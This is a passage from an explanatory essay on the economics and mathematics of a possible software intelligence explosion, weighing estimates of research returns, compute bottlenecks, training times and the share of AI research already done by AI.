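| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 24.6 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |

When r is 1.2, the equation gives singular growth, with efficiency becoming infinite after about nine years. Yet over the first three doublings, which take more than two and a half years, the doubling time shortens by only two and a half months. Anyone looking for this acceleration in noisy measurements might well miss it.

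The value of r determines whether progress speeds up after AIs take over AI research, but not how fast it is at the start. In their 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note that training a leading model takes far more compute than running it, so the chips that trained one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. They guess that so many extra researchers might cut the time AI efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two months, in a single jump at the start.

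### Estimating r from past progress

The equation treats human and AI labour alike, so Eth and Davidson argue that we can estimate r before AIs take over. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, then:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

For instance, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and research input every 18 months, r is 2.

The best data they found came from image recognition. The compute needed to train a program to a fixed standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field as the input and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

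Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Better prompts and scaffolds add to the gains from better training, and including them might double r. Including new abilities might double it again. Overall, they put r at about 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson also correct for the growing number of chips that AI companies had in those years, which let researchers run more experiments and try algorithms at scales nobody had explored. With hardware fixed, that source of easy discoveries would disappear, so they lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2. They consider a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely".

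The final range is centered near 1 on a ratio scale, and it depends on several unmeasured adjustments. Someone who accepted the chess or image-recognition data but guessed differently about scaffolds or hardware could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

Even an r below 1 could bring rapid change for a while. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software still becomes about 32 times better in ten months. They compare this very roughly to a year of recent progress from software and hardware together. If r were 3, the same gain would take less than two and a half months, and the fifth doubling would take under five days. Either way, r would eventually fall towards zero as software approached the best possible use of the chips.

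### Many novices are not one expert

The Jones equation adds up all research labour into a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If the equation were right, enough first-year computer science students, or enough copies of a mediocre AI, would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

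Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AIs can do some, and only people can do the rest. Capability in this model is the share of tasks that AIs can do, and efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of inference compute. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If AIs become more efficient but can't do any more of the tasks, the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. When AIs can do nine-tenths of the tasks, output can rise at most tenfold if more work on one task can't make up for less on another. In Tadepalli's main case, more work on one task can partly make up for less on another, and the limit is about 370-fold. Output still stops rising at that limit, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

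If AIs become more capable without becoming more efficient, they can do more kinds of work, but the chips can't run more of them, so the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers. A fixed population cannot sustain even exponential growth when each discovery takes more work than the last.

The single returns ratio therefore becomes two, and both have to be greater than 1:

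r<sub>E</sub> = g<sub>ν</sub> ÷ g<sub>R</sub>

r<sub>C</sub> = g<sub>α</sub> ÷ ((1 − σ) × g<sub>R</sub>)

- r<sub>E</sub> is the returns ratio for efficiency, and r<sub>C</sub> is the one for capability.
- g<sub>ν</sub> is the growth rate of efficiency.
- g<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research input.
- g<sub>α</sub> is the rate at which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.
- σ (sigma) measures how far more work on one task can make up for less on another. It is 0 if it can't at all.

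The lower of the two ratios decides whether progress accelerates in the long run.

Tadepalli estimates how fast efficiency grew by combining four measurements. Half the weight goes to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, this implies that models became 3.2 times as efficient each year. The other measurements cover training for language models and image-recognition programs. Combined, the measurements imply that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. The research input, staff at leading AI companies, grew about 2.4-fold a year. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07.

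The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 but every 131 days from 2023 on. Tadepalli uses the faster rate but counts only about 46 percent of that growth, because the rest came from increases in training compute, which would stop if computing power were fixed. The next step is to estimate how much more research AIs could do with a longer horizon. METR has timed people on 96 of its longer tasks, and the spread of those times suggests that each doubling of the horizon lets AIs take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. This gives a capability ratio of 3.45.

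Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both ratios | – | – | 49% |

The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published estimates, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share, so it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The data also come from years when compute and staff were both growing, and some of the periods don't match. For example, the staff growth data start in late 2022, while the price data run only from April 2024 to November 2025.

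Tadepalli is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because efficiency's ratio is the lower one in 80 percent of the simulations. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, while 85 percent of the fifth where it grows fastest produce one.

A ratio of 1.07 would also produce only a slight acceleration. If no work is duplicated, each doubling of efficiency takes about 4 percent less time than the last. Starting from the recent pace of one doubling every nine months, a thousandfold gain would take a little over six years, compared with seven and a half at a constant pace. Progress would be more sudden only if the arrival of AI researchers greatly raised the starting pace or if r were much higher.

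The capability ratio is less reliable than it looks, because Tadepalli's main estimate of the distribution of long tasks depends on only 15 of the 96 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Using all 27 tasks longer than one hour would cut the ratio from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

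Tadepalli's model might underestimate the chance of an explosion in other ways. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that task. Part of the novice problem therefore remains, because within a task, excellent work still counts the same as a larger amount of adequate work. The model also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research.

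### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Tadepalli's model includes the compute used to run AI researchers but leaves out the compute used for training and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats training compute and experiment compute as separate possible bottlenecks.

A shortage of compute for experiments matters less if thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They use the elasticity of substitution, which describes how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the company barely changes the mix, the elasticity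 is close to zero, which suggests that researchers and compute are of little use without each other.

The condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on this number:

- If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce compute, and r only has to exceed 1, as in the simple model.
- If it is exactly 1, the bar is higher and depends on how much of the research budget goes on compute. If the share is two-thirds, a figure that Tadepalli cites, r has to exceed 3.
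- If it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on useful research effort. Progress then accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first calculation uses total research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which allows an explosion. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models and gives −0.10, which nearly rules one out. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

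Both calculations start from the same facts. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. Spending a larger share on something as it gets cheaper suggests that it is replacing something else, so compute and researchers look like substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

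The data can't show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second calculation most, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. The first calculation is also uncertain, because its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but the elasticity went from above 1 to below 1.

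The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model of any given quality, so researchers could run more experiments every year with the same chips.

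Better algorithms increase the number of useful experiments only if experiments on models of a fixed quality remain informative. If researchers have to test each idea at close to the full size of the newest model, better algorithms improve the experiment and the newest model equally, and the number of such tests stays the same. Whitfill and Wu add that learning from experiments a thousand times smaller gives researchers more experiments at the start but doesn't change the condition for an explosion if that factor stays constant. To change the condition, AIs would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests.

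Eth and Davidson also suggest that AIs could catch bugs before an experiment starts, pick better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Some of these gains can happen only once. If a third of experiments currently fail because of bugs, catching every bug would yield 50 percent more useful results, but no more than that. Choosing better experiments has no such obvious limit.

Counting experiments as an input also changes the estimate of r. Compute for experiments has grown even faster than staff, so it accounts for part of past progress. Tadepalli gives an alternative growth rate for research input that includes this compute, 1.15 instead of 0.86, which lowers the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.80. If the elasticity were exactly 1, the ratio would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate with fixed computing power.

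### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of r also differ because researchers disagree about how quickly AI software has been improving. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that much of the dispute over such an explosion comes from flawed data and models.

AI progress is hard to measure because systems soon become too capable for the tests used to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare models that were never given the same test. It estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

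In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with publicly known methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year. Some of the data gains came from collecting more of the web, which extra AI researchers can't repeat indefinitely, but they could keep improving how a company selects and cleans its text.

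At the other extreme, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post from December 2025, examines how much less compute later models need to match an earlier one. A commenter objected that a few wasteful models account for the result. If a company reaches a new level of ability by using a huge amount of compute on a mediocre method, the next company to reach it will seem remarkably efficient.

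The table turns each yearly gain into a value of r by dividing its logarithm by the same growth rate of research staff, 0.86.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 0.7 |
| Language-model training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Price of a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
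| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.1 |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 60-fold | 4.8 |

The first, third and fourth rows are measurements that Tadepalli uses. The comparison is rough because staff probably grew more slowly in the years some rows cover, which would raise r for those rows. The rows also measure different things. Cheaper training allows a better model for the same money, but only cheaper inference directly adds AI researchers. Even so, r ranges from 0.1 to almost 5, and an explosion requires it to be above 1.

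The lowest row reflects the problem that many new algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so their measured benefit grows as companies add compute. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues that traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale.

Substantial AI progress can continue even if computing power stops growing. An algorithm that AIs discover on today's large computers can immediately deliver its full benefit at that scale. But new algorithms would not gain the extra benefit that past ones did when companies later trained larger models.

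Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this loss is small, because AI companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. He illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a better one in 2026 with three times as many. The 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, which suggests a gain of about 3.3-fold. But with only the 2025 amount of compute, the gain from the 2026 methods might be 2.5-fold.

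In this example, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter, and so does r. An r of 3 would stay well above 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Because the main estimates are so close to 1, even a correction that Davidson considers small could determine whether progress accelerates.

AI progress has sped up, but so far this is poor evidence of a software feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40 percent that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. A new method can raise the pace once without causing further acceleration.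 Staff and compute were also growing, and Eth and Davidson's condition concerns what happens when neither grows.

Information from inside the companies could narrow the range. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high.

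Outsiders often estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of compute. If they believe that training compute grew tenfold when it only tripled, they attribute software gains to chips, and correcting the mistake would raise their estimates of r. If they overestimate compute by the same factor every year, correcting that would not raise their estimates, because the growth rate of compute would stay the same.

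Kaplan's figures are for training finished models. A company can train its best model with little compute after using far more on experiments to find out how. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So rapid algorithmic progress at Anthropic is compatible with either of Whitfill and Wu's results.

Whitfill and Wu hope to measure the elasticity directly with randomised trials. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare the improvements they find. If teams with half the chips found nearly as many improvements, a growing number of AI researchers could probably keep making progress on fixed hardware. If they found only half as many, the wait for compute to run experiments would matter more than the number of researchers.

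## How quickly can one improvement lead to the next?

A better algorithm speeds up research only after somebody builds a system that uses it. The returns ratio leaves out this delay, which can determine whether growth is very fast or, in theory, infinite.

Ord credits Ray Solomonoff with a series in which AI researchers run on the computers they speed up. Each doubling in speed therefore takes half as long as the one before (two years, one year, six months and so on), and infinitely many fit into four years.

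Now suppose that no round can take less than 3 months, perhaps because a chip factory needs that long to switch to a new design. The first four rounds still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later round takes 3 months. With four doublings a year, the computers become 16 times faster each year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
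|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

Without the minimum, the computers become a million times as fast about two minutes before the end of the fourth year, but with it, reaching that speed takes seven years and nine months.

### Solomonoff's equations and Moravec's refinement

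The original model also includes money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing would go on halving every four years if the number of computer scientists stayed the same, and that twice as many would halve it in two years. Machines as able as people could then join the profession. In symbols:

dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = A × c

- c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, which starts at 1.
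- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
- R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, as a share of what a whole extra community would cost at the start.
- A is a constant that makes x double every four years if c stays at 1.

If R is 0.1, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. The community less than doubles in the first five years, is about 12 times its original size after ten, and reaches 100 times six weeks before that point. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid, but he thought a hundredfold increase in those 11 years was very likely.

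In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest feedback between knowledge and computing power that would still make growth reach infinity in a finite time. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, but soon judged this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Growth still reached infinity when computing power rose only as the square of knowledge, which could happen if knowledge increased both the speed of each computer and the number of computers. When computing power rose in direct proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential.

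The same threshold appears if we count rounds. Suppose the first round takes 24 months and later rounds get shorter in one of three ways:

| Length of round n | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Time for infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the round before | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 48 months |
| 24 ÷ n<sup>2</sup> | 24 | 6 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 39.5 months |
| 24 ÷ n | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 | no limit |

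In the last row, the rounds become as short as you like, but they shrink too slowly for infinitely many to happen before any given date. A thousand rounds take about 15 years, and a million take about 29.

### What a smooth equation leaves out

Solomonoff and Moravec both used differential equations, as do most recent models of AI research. In these equations, the speed of progress at each instant depends on how good the AI is at that instant. This amounts to assuming that every improvement immediately helps with the next one.

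Ord illustrates a real feedback loop with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a smooth curve to approximate the rise, but in AI research a step can last months or years.

The difference between continuous growth and growth in steps is often modest when growth is exponential. At 100 percent annual interest, a bank turns one dollar into two if it pays interest once a year, and into $2.72 if it compounds continuously. With faster-than-exponential growth, the difference can be unlimited. Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current level. If growth is continuous, ability becomes infinite at the end of the first year. If growth happens in yearly steps, ability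 is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Each step adds a finite amount, so ability is finite on every date.

Ord borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations, where it is easy to see how it differs from doubling time. A fruit fly takes about a week to develop from an egg, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day. Davidson and colleagues calculate that one pair could become 202 adults in eight days. In general:

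doubling time = generation time ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(growth per generation)

Here the fly population grows 101-fold in eight days, so its doubling time is 8 ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(101), or 1.2 days, even though no fly matures in a day.

A falling doubling time therefore doesn't mean the rounds are getting shorter. Suppose an AI company always takes a year to build a new system, and the first four systems are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as good as their predecessors. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, halving each time as in Solomonoff's series. But the improvement is still finite after four years, when the AI is 32,768 times as good as it was at the start.

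### Ord's theorem

Ord proves exactly when growth in rounds is singular. Two conditions have to hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total. Ord calls this the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds, added together, exceed every finite number. This is the "boundlessness condition".

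If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite. If the second fails, even infinitely many rounds leave ability below some limit. If both hold, all the rounds finish by a fixed date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

The gains can shrink from one round to the next, as long as their sum has no limit. For example, the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never reaches 2. However large the gains are, they cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

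Ord gives two examples that show how sharp this division is. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies ability A by 2<sup>A</sup>. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two years, yet the growth is not singular. In the second example, round n takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/n to ability. This growth is singular, but ability takes about a hundred years to become infinite, and for the first decade it rises by roughly one point a year.

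So the theorem is useful for judging models that predict when a quantity will become infinite. But whether growth is singular is a poor measure of how soon it would matter to people, who would have far more reason to worry about the first example.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred growth of this non-singular kind. In Sandberg's summary of his reasoning, each stage of technology supplies better tools for the next, which produces exponential growth. Success also attracts more money and effort, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. In a 2003 discussion that Ord cites, Kurzweil doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

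The equation he favoured is dA/dt = k × A × log(A). Ord suggests it might arise if A is the number of AI researchers. Total output rises with A because each researcher contributes something, and each one's contribution might also rise slowly, as log(A), because researchers benefit a little from one another's work.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved a similar equation, with 1 + log(A) in place of log(A) and k equal to 1. If A starts at 1, it reaches 5.6 after one unit of time, 595 after two and about 190 million after three. It grows without bound but is finite at every point in time. If the factor 1 + log(A) is squared instead, A becomes infinite after one unit of time.

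This sensitivity makes Kurzweil's pattern, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, look like a lucky accident in smooth models. These models usually make the growth rate of ability, A, proportional to a power of A, and Moravec found that any power above 1 makes A infinite in a finite time. With a power of 1.1 this takes 10 units of time, and with 1.01 it takes 100. But if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, A cannot become infinite in a finite time, whatever the pattern of gains. Kurzweil's pattern is then the normal result whenever the gains rise more than in proportion to ability.

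Ord's example of monthly growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent belongs to the same class. If the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year. Someone who fitted a power of A to the first three months would wrongly predict that the measure reaches infinity.

### Four phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. He considers it quite plausible that each would raise ability by a roughly constant percentage, in which case an explosion might go through four phases, which he numbers from zero:

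- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more and more of the work, and rounds shorten towards machine speed. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** Rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- **Phase 3:** AI approaches some ceiling, and growth slows down and stops.

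In Solomonoff's series with a three-month minimum, phase 0 is the period before AI takes over, when speed doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. In phase 1, the rounds shorten to three months. In phase 2, speed grows 16-fold a year. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in phase 2 would be linear.

Even a one-time speed-up in research could be dangerous. Ord considers AI that makes research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and a company three months ahead of its rival would have a lead that now takes two and a half years to build. AI safety research and the company's own deliberations might not speed up as much. Solomonoff raised a similar worry in 1985, when he asked readers to imagine people first encountering relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons,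 lasers and computers in a single year.

### From agent software to chip factories

The lengths of actual rounds in AI development differ enormously.

| What improves | What one round involves | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model | Seconds to hours |
| Post-training | Training an existing model further, for example on tasks with checkable answers | About a day for some changes, longer for others |
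| Pre-training | Training a new model from scratch | About three months |
| Chip design | Designing a better chip, adapting factories and printing a large stock | Many months |
| Chip production | Building more factories | Years |

The shortest rounds don't necessarily bring the fastest progress. AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent, tried a new version about every two hours but rejected most of them. Ord expects loops like this to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside the agent stays the same.

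Pre-training is slower and has not been getting faster. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020. GPT-4 took 95 days, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100, the largest Llama 3.1 model took 89 and Grok 3 took 90. Based on 38 leading language models, Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Ord's first condition requires the opposite trend, though the data run only to mid-2025.

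Companies lengthened their training runs to get more computation out of the chips they had. Longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile, because a company that waits can start with better algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve at a rate g per year, a run that has to finish by a certain date achieves the most if it lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. The rate g is then ln(3) + ln(1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. If the trend since 2020 continued, training runs would reach that length around 2027.

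The same calculation suggests that faster research would lead companies to choose shorter training runs, because a model that took nine months to train would be out of date before it was finished. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the longest worthwhile run would last about a month.

Training is also only part of a round. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the final run as the last step in a long process of exploration. Companies first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

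Release dates are a rough guide to how long the whole cycle takes. In March 2025, Forethought put the time between releases of leading models at one to two years. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by November 17 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of Fable 5.2. But a new version can come from more post-training rather than from training a new model, and companies often work on several models at once. According to Epoch AI, weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement.

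### Training every new model from scratch

If AIs took over AI research, they might discover better algorithms faster than anyone could train models that used them. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress but not prevent it.

The argument starts from a rough estimate that AI software has to double in efficiency five times before software progress becomes twice as fast, which corresponds to a returns ratio of 1.25 in the simplest model. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. Researchers can achieve this with one more doubling of efficiency if they use it to train an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five,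 so the ratio falls to 1.2 and acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise speed up very sharply. If one doubling of efficiency were otherwise enough to double the pace of progress, the need to retrain would add a second.

Forethought also simulated what would happen if AI suddenly took over research while training runs were still long. In the simulation, software efficiency at first doubles about every month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. Half the compute goes to research and half to retraining. The table shows how many months pass in the model before software becomes infinitely good.

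| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take 20 percent longer if companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI does all the research, and two to three and a half times as long if they have not. If the first run takes 100 days, Forethought thinks an explosion in under ten months is unlikely, unless improvements that need no new model turn out to be large.

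Both calculations satisfy Ord's first condition by assuming that training runs can keep getting shorter without limit. They also assume that engineers can split a run across as many chips as necessary. Forethought admits that if engineers can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

A minimum training time would rule out the infinity, but it might still leave people little time. Davidson and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that software could become about 10<sup>12</sup> times as efficient before it reached physical limits, which is about 40 doublings. If each new model doubled efficiency and took three months to train, those doublings would take ten years. If each took a week, they would take about nine months.

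### Three types of explosion

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* combines the software loop with two slower ones. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research of companies that design chips and chipmaking machines. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also build the factories. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software first, because the work is done entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own employees doing it.

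| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Total room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months | About 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months | About 75% | 10<sup>18</sup>-fold |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Years | About 90% | 10<sup>23</sup>-fold |

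The percentages are rough judgements and don't account for obstacles such as regulation. They increase down the table because each type of explosion adds another source of progress, and because robots that can build more robots face weaker diminishing returns than researchers do. The last type is therefore the most likely to accelerate eventually, though it starts most slowly.

The three loops can also affect one another's speed. In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues call "rapid", software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to make chips. In the "bumpy" scenario, software stalls after a thousandfold gain, and further progress has to wait for hardware. In the "gradual" scenario, software and chip design together are not enough to speed up growth, which stays at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until factories begin to multiply.

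Ord disagrees with Davidson and colleagues mainly about how far the delays can shrink. Davidson and colleagues consider it conceivable that AI's effective compute, a measure that combines hardware and better algorithms, could eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. They point out that fruit flies already double their total brain matter about that quickly, though they concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs. Ord thinks AI could substantially shorten most of these rounds of improvement, but expects each to have some minimum length. The two views are compatible, since a minimum of one day would still rule out singular growth.

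The supply of AI chips is growing fast, but its growth is not accelerating. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computing power sold can double in less time than it takes to build a factory, partly because the chips improve. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65 percent in number but doubled in computing power.

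More chips can also shorten the software loop. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A training run that took 90 days in one data centre would take 45 in another with twice the computing capacity, if engineers could spread the work evenly. So far, companies have mostly used the extra capacity to train larger models.

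### What measurements can reveal

Ord stresses that nobody can confirm or rule out singular growth from measurements over a limited period without assuming a particular equation. Both of his conditions depend on every future round. In the first table, the two versions of Solomonoff's series are identical for the first 45 months, after which the fifth round takes three months in one version and one and a half in the other.

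Growth towards an infinity can also look ordinary for a long time. In Moravec's simplest model, computer speed is 1/s, where s is the time left before the infinity. Eight years before the end, speed is growing by about 13 percent a year. Moravec writes that one year before the end, the curve "might be mistaken for exponential".

Measurements showing that each one percent gain in ability raises the speed of progress by more than one percent would still be some evidence for an explosion, and a smaller effect would be some evidence against one. But near that threshold, tiny differences lead to completely different futures, and measures of intelligence are rough. Chip sales are far easier to count, yet Epoch AI can't tell whether their growth has slowed further since 2024. It appears to have, but the result is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of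 Nvidia chips.

Generation times are easier to interpret. If a company needs at least three months to train a successor, it can complete at most four generations one after another in a year, whatever curve best fits its past progress. This limits the number of generations but not the gain from each. A company can also improve its agents' software between training runs. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pre-training and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers.

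## How far has AI taken over AI research so far?

By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. An outside assessment that autumn found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. So a version of Good's loop is already running, though people are still part of it. The dispute is over whether the loop is strong enough to keep speeding itself up.

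The published figures measure four different things. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends half of them coding. If an AI takes over the coding and needs only 5 hours of direction, the same work takes the researcher 25 hours.

| Quantity | In this example |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 50% |
| Time saved per worker | 15 hours out of 40 |
| Research output in a full week | 1.6 times as much |
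| Pace of model progress | 1.3 times as fast |

The last row assumes that half of all progress comes from research and half from growing compute, which the AI doesn't affect. A company could truthfully report any of the four numbers.

### A quarter of the work

Anthropic released its figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figure is based on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where AI works entirely on its own. At level 4, called "AI-led", Claude does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

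IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built the index:

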